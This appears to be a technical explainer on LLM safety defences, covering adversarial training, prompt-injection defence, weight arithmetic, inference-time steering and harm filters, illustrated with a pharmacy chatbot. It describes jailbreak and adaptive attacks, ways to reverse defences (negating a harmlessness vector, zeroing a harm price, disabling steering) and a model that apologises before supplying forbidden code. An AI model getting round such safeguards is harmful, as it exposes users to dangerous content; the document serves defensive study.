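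This result has two limitations. An automatic text search still broke the trained Llama model, often by getting it to answer in another language or in informal English. The team also included 150 prompts from XSTest, the over-refusal test, in the training data, then tested on different prompts of the same style.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOOR, which has no inner search. DOOR addresses a weakness in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which RACO also uses. DPO trains less on an example once the gap between the safe and the harmful answer is wide, even if the safe answer is still improbable. With the paper's settings, if the safe answer becomes 100 times as likely as at the start and the harmful one does not change, the weight DPO gives this example falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

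DOOR uses separate losses for refusal and unlearning. The refusal loss trains the model to refuse even after the opening of a harmful answer, and its gradient does not shrink as refusals become more likely relative to harmful answers. The unlearning loss lowers the probability of known harmful answers. The total loss is *α* times the sum of these two plus (1 − *α*) times the loss on ordinary examples, with *α* = 0.2. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that turn an answer into a refusal. If a safety-trained model gives "cannot" a probability of 64% at some position and the original model gives it 2%, the weight is (0.64/0.02)^(1/5) = 2. A word with the same probability under both models gets a weight of 1.

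On Llama-3-8B, W-DOOR cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the answer from 54.7% to 3.4%, compared with 21.0% for DPO. It reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several turns much less, from 52.1% to 44.7%. Its training data contained no long conversations, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a reason for the smaller drop.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small network to correct the model's activations as it runs. An inner step takes activations from requests the model refuses and searches for directions that would make it comply, favouring those the network corrects least strongly. An outer step trains the network to push the resulting activations back towards refusal, with a heavy penalty for changing activations from harmless requests. The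 search uses no examples of real jailbreaks.

On Mistral-7B, the average harm score over six attack types fell from 59.7% to 5.3%. The team also tested adaptive attackers on that model, using one type of attack. The harm score for that type was 7.1% without adaptation, 12.6% when the attacker optimised against the defended model, and 15.5% when the attacker also used the correcting network's gradients. The highest of these is well below the undefended model's 63.3%, but more than twice the score without adaptation.

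All three teams tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against the same type of text search:

| Method | Text-search attack | Over-refusal measure | General ability | Attackers left to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 27.1% → 13.3% | 2.8% → 2.4% | 65.9% → 65.2% | Several turns; other languages |
| DOOR | 30.7% → 9.3% | 40.9% → 40.7% | 57.7% → 56.5% | One who knows the defence and adapts over several turns |
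| W-DOOR | 30.7% → 9.3% | 40.9% → 44.0% | 57.7% → 57.3% | As for DOOR |
| Simulated activations | 29.8% → 4.3% | 7.4% → 16.6% | 61.7% → 61.1% | Several turns; adaptive attackers of other types |

The requests, graders and ability tests differ, so changes within a row mean more than differences between rows. Even on the same over-refusal test, XSTest, the starting figures are 2.8% for ReFAT and 40.9% for DOOR. XSTest also contains harmful prompts, and DOOR's figure may be higher because it includes refusals of those. If so, DOOR's over-refusal figures are weak evidence of how it affects harmless requests. The loss of usefulness is clearer for the steering method, which more than doubled refusals of harmless look-alikes on Llama and raised them from 1.7% to 20.7% on Mistral.

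### Text attacks for prompt injection

Searching for attacks in text has become practical for at least one kind of attack, prompt injection. In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*) trained models against prompt injections that another model had refined over as many as 240 attempts. They ran the searches for a batch of examples in parallel and released the resulting attacks as training data, so other developers can skip the search.

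They also changed the loss. DPO compares the model with its undefended original, which is a poor reference when the original obeys injections. Suppose the original answers the user's question with probability 10% and follows an injected instruction with probability 80%. If the trained model makes the two equally likely, its ratio of right to wrong answers is already eight times the original's, so DPO's gradient weight falls to 1/9 of its maximum (with the strength setting β at 1). SecPO instead uses the original's probabilities for the same two responses when the document contains no injection, say 90% and 0.1%. The trained model's ratio is then 900 times lower than the reference, and the gradient weight stays above 99% of its maximum. This reference also protects usefulness, because it is based on how the original model answers with a clean document.

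On AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools, the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded at least once in 800 tries on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence. Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss of performance on nine tests of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics. The new defence would suit the pharmacy's problem with instructions in supplier pages, provided the pharmacy's software marks those pages as untrusted. It does not address customers who attempt jailbreaks.

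### How the training goes wrong

Refusal of harmless prompts is the most common failure, and a careless test can miss it. Chat models expect each message in a fixed format. Earlier researchers had used that format to test the R2D2 model's safety but not its usefulness. When Xhonneux and colleagues used it for ordinary questions too, R2D2 often refused them. They checked for this failure with 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful training examples. The pharmacy's team can write a similar set and run it in the format the live system uses.

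Robustness can also be limited to the kind of disturbance used in training. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that directly removes the refusal feature succeeded 10.4% of the time against ReFAT, which had trained on that removal, and 36.5% against CAT. The ranking of defences can also depend on the attack. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a rival defence allowed 33.8% of attacks that supply the answer's opening, ten times as many as W-DOOR, but only 21.3% of multi-turn attacks, fewer than half as many as W-DOOR. A large gap between success rates for familiar and unfamiliar attacks suggests that a defence has this limitation.

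Answers may become shorter or vaguer without lowering scores on multiple-choice tests, which require only a letter. CAT lowered Mistral's score on one such test by 1.3 points in Yu and colleagues' experiments, but it lowered a Mistral model's win rate by 75 points in Fu and Wang's. The training settings differed, but no multiple-choice score could have shown a loss of that kind. A length-controlled win rate detects poor answers but corrects for length, so the team should also record answer length and have pharmacists mark what is missing.

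Some robustness gains disappear under a stricter grader. Training a model on a fixed apology teaches it to apologise, but not necessarily to withhold the harmful content. In one ReFAT failure, the model apologised in Italian and then supplied the forbidden code. If scores from a grader that looks for refusal phrases improve much more than human ratings, the model has mostly learned to produce the phrase.

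### Choosing the weight

The team can't rely on a published value of *α* for the pharmacy. DOOR's 0.2 gives safety a weight of 0.2 and ordinary examples a weight of 0.8, a ratio of 1 to 4, while CAT's 0.5 gives a ratio of 1 to 2. The data and losses also differ. The team therefore has to try several values, spaced by a constant factor, and keep everything else fixed. At Fu and Wang's training times, ten runs would take about three hours, so the attacks used for testing are likely to take longer than the training.

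Each value of *β* is worth running more than once. When Fu and Wang varied *β* on Vicuna, attack success for the text search was 12.0% at 0.4, 16.4% at 0.5, 30.0% at 0.6 and 17.0% at 0.8. A single run per setting cannot rule out chance as the cause of a jump like this. The team should also save versions from partway through training, because the last may not be the best. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the robustness came in the first pass through the data, while over-refusal often continued to fall later.

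The team then plots attack success against task accuracy, and again against over-refusal. An invented sweep might look like this:

| *α* | Task accuracy | Attack success, familiar attackers | Over-refusal | Attack success, new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 24% | 1.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 89% | 12% | 1.9% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 8% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 9% | 4.1% | – |
| 0.8 | 79% | 3% | 12.0% | – |

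The run at 0.4 can be ruled out because the run at 0.2 beats it on all three measures. The run at 0.05 exceeds the pharmacy's 15% limit on attacks. The run at 0.8 is the most robust, but it falls below the 85% floor on accuracy and exceeds the 3% limit on over-refusal. That leaves the runs at 0.1 and 0.2, of which the run at 0.1 is more accurate and looks safe enough.

Retesting with attackers not used in training reverses the choice. These attackers should include a multi-turn attack, one in another language and one that adapts to the defence. The run at 0.1 now fails the 15% limit, and the run at 0.2 passes. Its 12% rate on 1,000 forbidden requests has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it stays under the limit.

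The team should reserve at least one other kind of attack for the release test, because an attacker no longer counts as new once the team has used its results to choose between runs.

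## Changing the balance after training

A trained model has one balance between helpfulness and caution, but the pharmacy chain may need several. Its pharmacists could use franker answers about overdoses than the public should get, and a new rule might tighten the limit on harmful answers a month after launch. Retraining for every change would be slow, and the chain may not have access to the weights. Several methods change the balance of a finished model instead. One needs the model's weights and another needs its activations, while others need only alternative answers to choose from or the input and output text. Someone could also use any of these methods to shift the balance in the wrong direction.

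### Adding and averaging weights

Models trained from the same starting point can be combined by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest way is to average them. If *θ*₁ holds the weights of a model trained for helpfulness and *θ*₂ those of one trained for harmlessness, the developer uses

*λ*₁*θ*₁ + *λ*₂*θ*₂, with *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ = 1.

Every mixture lies between the two trained models, so averaging cannot make a model more cautious than *θ*₂ by moving further in the same direction. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, remove this restriction by working with differences. They use direct preference optimisation to train four models from one base. One learns to prefer helpful answers and one harmless answers. For the other two, the team swaps the labels, so these models learn to prefer unhelpful and harmful answers. Subtracting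 each from its opposite gives two preference vectors:

*φ*_help = *θ*_helpful − *θ*_unhelpful and *φ*_harmless = *θ*_harmless − *θ*_harmful.

The developer then adds them to the base model in any proportion:

*θ* = *θ*_base + *η*_help *φ*_help + *η*_harmless *φ*_harmless.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the helpful model, 0.46 in the unhelpful one, 0.47 in the harmless one and 0.53 in the harmful one. The difference is 0.10 between the helpful and unhelpful models and −0.06 between the harmless and harmful ones. With both *η* set to 1, adding these differences to the base weight gives 0.54. Halving *η*_help gives 0.49 instead. Doing this for every weight in the model takes seconds and needs no graphics card.

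Liang and colleagues tested how the vectors combine on Llama-3.2-3B, adding two more for supportive counselling and honesty. The scores come from preference models and have no natural unit, but higher scores are better.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
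| The same, plus counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same, plus honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness improved together, but the counselling vector lowered both and reduced honesty to below the base model's score. To trace the trade-off curve, the team varied the two main settings on an 8-billion-parameter model. Between −1 and 1, both scores moved smoothly in the intended direction. A finer sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs, and when both settings rose together, the results peaked near 1. One likely reason for the small conflict is that the two vectors point partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 (1 means the same direction and 0 no relation).

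The method offered a different compromise from models trained for both objectives, but not a better one. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness with preference vectors, compared with 1.58 and 5.44 with Safe RLHF. Human raters also found the combined model more helpful, giving its answers a win rate of 77.5% against 31.8% for Safe RLHF, but Safe RLHF led on harmlessness by 55.0% to 52.2%. The combined model also refused less, with an average refusal score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 817 harmless factual questions, compared with 0.21. This advantage seems to depend on the training algorithm, because the refusal score rose to 0.70 when Liang and colleagues built the vectors with reinforcement learning instead.

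Preparing the vectors took four hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 19 hours for Safe RLHF, and the finished model needs no more compute per answer than the original. However, the chain needs access to the weights and must load a separate copy of the model for each balance it offers at the same time. The vectors also create a risk of misuse, because a negative *η*_harmless reverses the effect. Anyone with the base model and the harmlessness vector can make a more harmful model in seconds. The method also involves training a deliberately harmful model, and the team should delete that model or restrict access to it. Liang and colleagues recommend usage guidelines and safety checks for any release. Their tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they provide little evidence about adaptive attackers.

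### Choosing words as the model writes

A team can also leave the model's weights unchanged and choose between candidate continuations as it generates text. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* to protect whichever objective is doing worst, as the max-min rule does. In their algorithm, RMOD, the model drafts several candidates for the next block of text. A value function for each objective then predicts how the finished answer would score if the model continued from each candidate.

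Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether to double up after a missed dose, and the model drafts three continuations that are equally likely:

| Candidate (invented) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score at *w* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names a number of tablets at once | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.515 |
| B: gives the usual rule and asks which medicine it is | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.645** |
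| C: says only that the customer should see a doctor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.540 |

RMOD first looks for the least favourable weights. With a weight of *w* on helpfulness and 1 − *w* on harmlessness, it minimises the average over the candidates of

exp(10 × weighted score).

The number 10 is a setting that controls how far RMOD may depart from the model's usual choices. The average is about 447 at *w* = 0.3, 342 at *w* = 0.45 and 432 at *w* = 0.6, so the worst case is near 0.45. RMOD then adds candidate B, which has the highest score at those weights, and repeats the calculation for the next block, so the weights can change several times within one answer.

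This procedure does not always choose the candidate with the best minimum. Suppose B had scored 0.5 on both objectives. Its lowest score would still be the best of the three, but the worst-case weight would now be about 0.48, and A would win with 0.536 against 0.500 for B and 0.516 for C. The assistant would then give A, which has a harmlessness of only 0.2. No weighted sum would select B, because it lies below the line joining A and C. The theory behind RMOD allows a random choice between A and C, which would score better on average, but each customer receives only one answer. The team would therefore need to set a separate minimum for harmlessness.

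RMOD requires software that can continue a partial answer in several ways, and value functions trained on the model's own answers. In the example, the model generates about three times as much text and RMOD adds six predictions per block, though longer blocks reduce the total number of predictions. Son and colleagues tested the method with up to ten objectives and report higher worst-case rewards than the methods they compared it with. RMOD gives users no weight to lower, but whoever chooses the objectives controls the outcome. If someone added humour to the pharmacy's list, RMOD would favour funnier answers whenever humour scored lowest.

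Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a limit instead. Their method, LARA, keeps the limit on average cost from Safe RLHF but applies it without retraining. It ranks answers by

*r* − *λc*,

with reward *r*, cost *c* and price of harm *λ*. Let the three candidates now be complete answers, with a cost equal to 1 minus harmlessness, i.e., 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. A wins if *λ* is below 0.5, B wins between 0.5 and 2, and C wins above 2.

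The team sets *λ* once, using a small set of calibration prompts. It generates several answers to each prompt and scores them. For a given *λ*, the theoretically best policy draws each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times

exp((*r* − *λc*)/*β*),

where *β* controls how closely the policy stays to the original model. The average cost under this policy never rises as *λ* increases, so the team can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the three answers are the whole calibration set, *β* is 0.2 and the limit on average cost is 0.35. A price of 1 gives an average cost of 0.45, which is too high, and a price of 2 gives 0.26, which is stricter than necessary. A price of 1.5 gives 0.35.

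The easiest way to apply *λ* is Best-of-*N*, in which the model writes *N* complete answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. Chittepu and colleagues interpret the limit as applying directly to methods that choose between whole answers, and call its use for individual words a heuristic. In the example, however, *λ* = 1.5 was calculated for a weighted draw that would sometimes return C, whereas Best-of-*N* always returns B, whose cost of 0.4 exceeds the limit. The team should therefore measure the average cost of the answers customers would receive, and raise *λ* if necessary.

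In the experiments, Best-of-*N* performed best among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, and it came close to fine-tuned models. It needs only finished answers, so the pharmacy could use it with a model it reaches over the internet. With *N* = 8, however, each reply takes about eight times as much computation to generate, plus the scoring. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calibration can be sensitive to a mismatch between its prompts and those in real use. Attackers' prompts create such a mismatch. The chain should also prevent users from changing *λ*, because when *λ* is 0 the software returns the most helpful of the eight answers, however harmful it is.

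### Steering with one strength setting

Choosing between drafts does not help if all of them are harmful. A team with access to the model's activations can instead correct an answer while the model is writing it. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained four small classifiers to predict from one layer's activations whether an answer is safe. They built the training data from 320 harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, and gave every token's activation the label of the whole answer. This produced about 2.75 million training examples, but it also labelled the harmless opening words of harmful answers as unsafe.

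The method, BarrierSteer, merges the classifiers into one function *b*, which is at or above 0 for activations that all four consider safe. If the current activation *h* has a negative score, BarrierSteer changes the step from the previous token's activation as little as possible, subject to

∇*b*(*h*) · *u* + *αb*(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here *u* is the corrected step, ∇*b*(*h*) is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest, and *α* is the strength. If *b*(*h*) is −2, the step must raise the score by at least 0.02 when *α* = 0.01, and by at least 2 when *α* = 1. A formula gives *u* directly, so the software does not have to search for it.

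Tran and colleagues measured seven strengths on Qwen2-1.5B, six of which appear here. The fixed attacks apply the nine kinds of attack used in training to 80 new harmful requests. The adaptive attack was not used in training. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Strength *α* | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
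| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 74.1% | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The weakest setting stops nearly all the fixed attacks and hardly affects over-refusal, so a team that tested only those attacks would choose it. However, the adaptive attack still succeeds more than half the time at that strength. Raising *α* to 0.01 cuts its success rate to 24.8% with very little extra over-refusal, and Tran and colleagues use this value in their main comparison. At 0.1, the adaptive attack succeeds 12.7% of the time, but the model refuses 60.1% of harmless look-alikes. If the pharmacy applied its 15% limit to the adaptive attack, it would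 have to accept that many refusals or look for another defence. The increase in the adaptive column from 1.3% to 9.3% may be due to chance, since results at 0.5 had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs.

Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score roughly halves even at BarrierSteer's weakest strength, although Tran and colleagues say that the method preserves usefulness. The drop may be specific to this model or to the test set-up, because three other ways of changing activations caused a similar drop on the same model. On the other three models, BarrierSteer at a strength of 0.01 lowered the score by less than 2 points or not at all.

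Robustness to the adaptive attack varied much more between models. At a strength of 0.01, the attack's success rate fell from 72% to 1.6% on Llama-2-7B and from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral-8B. On Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 70% to 53%, even though no fixed attack succeeded on that model. A strength chosen on one model therefore can't be assumed to work well on another.

Classifiers trained separately can also work together. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 kinds of harm, including private information and harmful misinformation. A single classifier lowered Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together lowered it to 0.9%. The pharmacy could add a classifier for a new kind of harm without retraining the others, then check again for over-refusal.

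Each BarrierSteer correction took 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen2-1.5B. If every token of a 200-token answer needed one, the delay would be about half a second. SaP, an earlier method that searches for each correction, would add 38 seconds. BarrierSteer runs inside the model, so the chain would have to host the model itself. Anyone who can change the serving software can turn the correction off. A customer who sees only text cannot do this, but can still look for inputs that the classifiers misjudge. The mathematical guarantee does not cover those inputs, because it holds only if the classifiers recognise unsafe activations correctly.

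### Searching over prompts and surrounding code

Teams that can only send text to a model can still change the instructions around each request. *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) automates this with an evolutionary search over prompts. A language model first paraphrases a starting prompt. It then reviews the prompt's task errors and unsafe answers to improve it, working on one objective until progress stops before turning to the other. After each stage, the search keeps the prompts that score best on one objective among those with similar scores on the other. Finally, it combines pairs of surviving prompts and ranks the results by a weighted sum of their scores on the two objectives.

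The output is a list of prompts rather than a single winner. On a spelling task, the prompt ranked first with equal weights had 61% accuracy and gave safe answers to 93.3% of harmful questions, while the fifth had 69% and 79.3%. A prompt from an earlier search for accuracy alone had 72% and 40.7%. Each task had only 50 test questions, so an accuracy of 61% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the first prompt may be as accurate as the fifth. The difference in safety is more reliable because it rests on 150 questions, though a model did the grading. (Anyone who reuses the weight *α* should check its direction. The text defines it as the weight on security, but in the results a higher *α* goes with higher accuracy and lower security.)

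A prompt can tell a model to check its work, but it cannot make the surrounding software call the model a second time. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, therefore search over the harness, the Python code that writes prompts, calls the model and processes its answers. A coding agent, Claude Code, reads earlier versions and records of their mistakes, then writes a new version. The software accepts it only if it improves

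*R* = accuracy + *λ*ₛ × safety − *λ*ₜ × tokens.

The safety weight *λ*ₛ is 1, and *λ*ₜ makes 1,000 tokens worth one percentage point of accuracy. A harness with 60% accuracy, 70% safety and 1,000 tokens per answer scores 0.60 + 0.70 − 0.01 = 1.29. One that raises accuracy to 62% with the same safety but uses 4,000 tokens scores 1.28, so the search would reject it. A version with 65% accuracy, 66% safety and 1,000 tokens scores 1.30 and would replace the first despite being less safe, so a team with a limit on unsafe answers would have to enforce it separately.

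Mukherjee and Tanjim evaluated the method in 17 domains on 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Seven domains contain synthetic tasks such as mathematics and coding, seven are public benchmarks, and three test safety. The safety domains are close to the pharmacy's problem because a user's circumstances can make an ordinary request unsafe, as when a user with hepatitis asks the system to buy tequila. Half of the score comes from refusing such requests and half from helping people for whom the same request is harmless, so a system that refuses everyone scores only 0.5. The resulting harness classifies the user's profile before deciding how to respond.

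| Measure | Accuracy-only search | MoMHa |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume over accuracy, safety and token efficiency | 0.362 | 0.481 |
| Safety score | 0.569 | 0.781 |
| Accuracy on the seven synthetic tasks | 0.478 | 0.539 |

Optimising all three objectives together also did better than optimising accuracy first and token use later. Joint optimisation averaged 0.611 over the synthetic and safety domains, against 0.584 for the two-stage search, and used 95 fewer tokens per example. Mukherjee and Tanjim explain that the two-stage search settles the structure of the code before it optimises token use. For example, it may keep two checking calls where one call for uncertain answers would be enough.

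The 21-point gap in safety reflects more than the addition of safety to the reward. In the safety domains, the accuracy-only system used a fixed, hand-prepared harness and did not search for a better one, so the gap also includes the benefit of searching in those domains. Some of the gap also comes from written safety guidance for the coding agent, without which MoMHa's safety score fell to 0.716.

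The safety score is based on only 150 test examples, 50 from each domain. If each example counted as a simple success or failure, MoMHa's score of 0.781 would have a margin of error of about 7 points. That is small enough to confirm its lead over the accuracy-only system, but not over TextGrad, a prompt-improvement method that scored 0.747. Running the same examples on 12 models shows how results vary between models, but does not add new examples. The paper's joint score, accuracy times safety divided by the logarithm of the token count, is also hard to interpret. MoMHa's average figures give about 0.06 by that formula, but the reported value is 0.482, so the separate measures are safer to rely on.

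Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, judged safety both during the search and in the final test. The search may therefore have found answers that this judge rates as safe but a pharmacist would not. Mukherjee and Tanjim cross-check with a second judge, but two models can make the same mistakes.

None of the safety tests included an adaptive attacker. The test users disclose their circumstances honestly, but a user could easily mislead a harness that decides based on profiles by leaving out a condition or inventing a profession. MoMHa's results are evidence of a better balance between accuracy, safe behaviour and cost, but not of adversarial robustness.

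For each synthetic task, the search made about 100 evaluations, or about 5,000 test answers, in addition to the coding agent's own work. The finished harnesses averaged 672 tokens per example on these tasks, compared with 2,229 for DSPy, a prompt-optimisation method with almost the same accuracy. They were developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave the best joint score on 8 of the 12 models. On o4-mini, a reasoning model, MoMHa did worse than asking for step-by-step reasoning, so the pharmacy should repeat its tests whenever the developer replaces the model.

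Anyone who can edit the harness can remove its checks, but the harness is ordinary code, so the chain can review and record every change. The coding agent is also a risk because it writes software that the chain will run. MoMHa blocks harnesses that contain forbidden commands and runs the rest in an isolated environment with limits on time and model calls.

### Choosing a method by access and evidence

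If the pharmacy chain reaches its model only through a text service, it can use Best-of-*N* with LARA or search over prompts and code. The search is the more practical starting point because the chain pays for most of it once, while Best-of-*N* multiplies the cost of every reply. If the chain hosts the model and is mainly concerned about attacks, BarrierSteer has the most relevant evidence because it is the only one of these methods with reported results against an adaptive attack. Whichever method it uses, the chain should test each setting in full and put the pharmacist setting behind a verified login.

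| Method | Access needed | Cost | How to reverse it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | Weights | Four training runs; nothing extra per answer | Reload the original weights | Moderate for helpfulness and harmlessness: three models, with human raters; weak for robustness |
| RMOD | Partial answers, plus value functions | Several drafts of every block | Return to ordinary writing | Moderate for the worst-scoring objective; weak for robustness |
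| LARA with Best-of-*N* | Finished answers, plus reward and cost models | *N* answers for every reply | Change *λ* or return one answer | Moderate for average harm; weak for robustness |
| BarrierSteer | Activations | Labelled harmful answers for training; 2.4 ms per corrected token on a small model | Change *α* or switch it off | Moderate for robustness: four models and an adaptive attack, with very uneven results |
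| Prompt and code search | Text only | Thousands of test answers for MoMHa; then the tokens the harness uses | Restore the previous file | Moderate for accuracy and cost; weaker for safe behaviour; none for robustness |

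## Setting filters and choosing the operating point

The pharmacy's team must now decide how strictly to filter its trained model. The version trained with *α* = 0.2 answers 88% of questions correctly, refuses 2.5% of legitimate requests and fails against 12% of attacks by new attackers. The chain allows at most 3% over-refusal, so a filter can block no more than another 0.5% of legitimate requests. Within that limit, the team has to decide how many legitimate requests it is willing to block for each additional attack it stops.

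### One threshold and two kinds of error

A filter gives each exchange (a request and its answer) a score for how harmful it looks, and blocks the exchange if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate customers. Suppose the team tests three thresholds on 100,000 exchanges that include 100 attacks, 12 of which would succeed without a filter:

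| Threshold (invented) | Legitimate requests blocked by the filter | Attacks that still succeed | Over-refusal by model and filter together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 12 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 6 | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 1 | 4.5% |

Going from no filter to a setting of 0.9 blocks about 17 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. Going from 0.9 to 0.6 blocks 100 for each additional attack, and going from 0.6 to 0.3 blocks 800. The 0.3 setting also breaks the 3% limit, so 0.6 is the strictest of these settings that the chain can use.

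Changing the threshold moves the system along a fixed curve, where fewer false alarms always mean more missed attacks. A better filter, with more training data or more context, moves the whole curve. If a supplier announces that its new filter has halved false alarms, the team should also ask what share of attacks it catches, because loosening the old filter's threshold could have halved them too.

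### Why most flags are false

Rare harms cause the same problem for filters as for graders: even an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a filter flags 5,000 exchanges, or 0.05% of the total. Even if it catches 95 of the harmful ones, the other 4,905 flags, or 98%, are false. The same filter lets through more than 99.95% of legitimate requests, so a critic could accurately cite the first percentage and a supplier the second.

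These numbers limit what the chain can reasonably do with a flag. If it closed an account after every flag, about 98% of the closed accounts would belong to innocent customers. If pharmacists spent two minutes on each flag, the 5,000 reviews would take 167 hours. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence, but false flags cluster too, because an innocent customer such as a hospice nurse may ask about lethal doses of morphine every week.

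### From the costs of error to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate one and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, and allowing has an expected cost of *pM*. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *M*).

If the chain considers a miss 500 times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block any request with at least a 1/501 (about 0.2%) chance of being an attack, even one that is 99% likely to be innocent. At that ratio, the chain should use the 0.6 setting in the table above, because it adds 100 wrongful blocks per attack stopped, while the next setting would add 800.

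Since the cost of a miss varies by subject, so should the threshold:

| Harm the filter is meant to stop (invented costs) | *M*/*B* | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting or crude answers | 10 | 9.1% |
| Ways round the prescription rules | 500 | 0.2% |
| Help with poisoning someone | 50,000 | 0.002% |

A filter's score rarely equals *p* in this formula, because developers often train filters on data that is half harmful, while perhaps one exchange in 100,000 on a live service is harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data, but on the live service the odds are about 9 in 100,000, or 0.009%. According to the table, the chain should block an exchange with that score if it is about poisoning and allow it if it is about the prescription rules.

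A wrongful block does less harm when the customer gets a cautious general answer instead of a bare refusal, so a filter with such a fallback can be stricter. A worried parent, for example, may get nothing from a refusal but would still be helped by a general answer. Safe-completion training lets the model itself respond this way. If a fallback answer cuts *B* to a tenth, a ratio of 500 becomes 5,000 and the threshold drops from 0.2% to 0.02%.

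*M* is the weak point of the method because nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the threshold will be wrong by about the same factor. For the most severe harms, the team may do better to limit the share of attacks missed, then see how many legitimate requests it has to block to stay within that limit.

### A cheap filter in front of a costly one

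Good filters are themselves language models, and running one on every exchange is expensive. In a cascade, a cheap filter reads everything and passes only doubtful exchanges to a better, more expensive one. If the two cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange and the first passes on a share *q*, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *qc*₂.

The first filter can flag exchanges much more readily than a filter that works alone, because the exchanges it flags go to a second filter instead of being refused. If it flags 10% of legitimate exchanges and the second filter blocks 0.4% of those, the cascade blocks only 0.04% of legitimate exchanges. However, the second filter can't catch harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If the first filter flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%, and improving the second filter can raise that to at most 98%.

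### Four systems from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It writes a set of rules on what to allow and block, called a "constitution", uses these rules to generate artificial examples, and trains the filter on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared four such systems, all aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

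The "last-generation" system has one filter for the request and a smaller one that reads the answer without the request. The exchange classifier reads both together, because some harmful answers look innocent without the request. The two-stage cascade first runs a filter that uses about a third of the main filter's compute and passes roughly 10% of traffic on to the main filter. By the formula above, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute of the main filter alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

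The production system replaces that first stage with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations the protected model computes anyway. For a mid-sized open model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

If the threshold were 0, a probe score of 2 and a filter score of −3 would give a combined score of −0.25, and the exchange would go through. With the same probe score, a filter score of −1 would give 0.65, and the exchange would be blocked. Combining the two works well because the mistakes of a probe and a separate filter tend to overlap less than those of two separate filters.

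Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack the systems and find their weaknesses. They looked for a single attack that would work on all eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals of live traffic |
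|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
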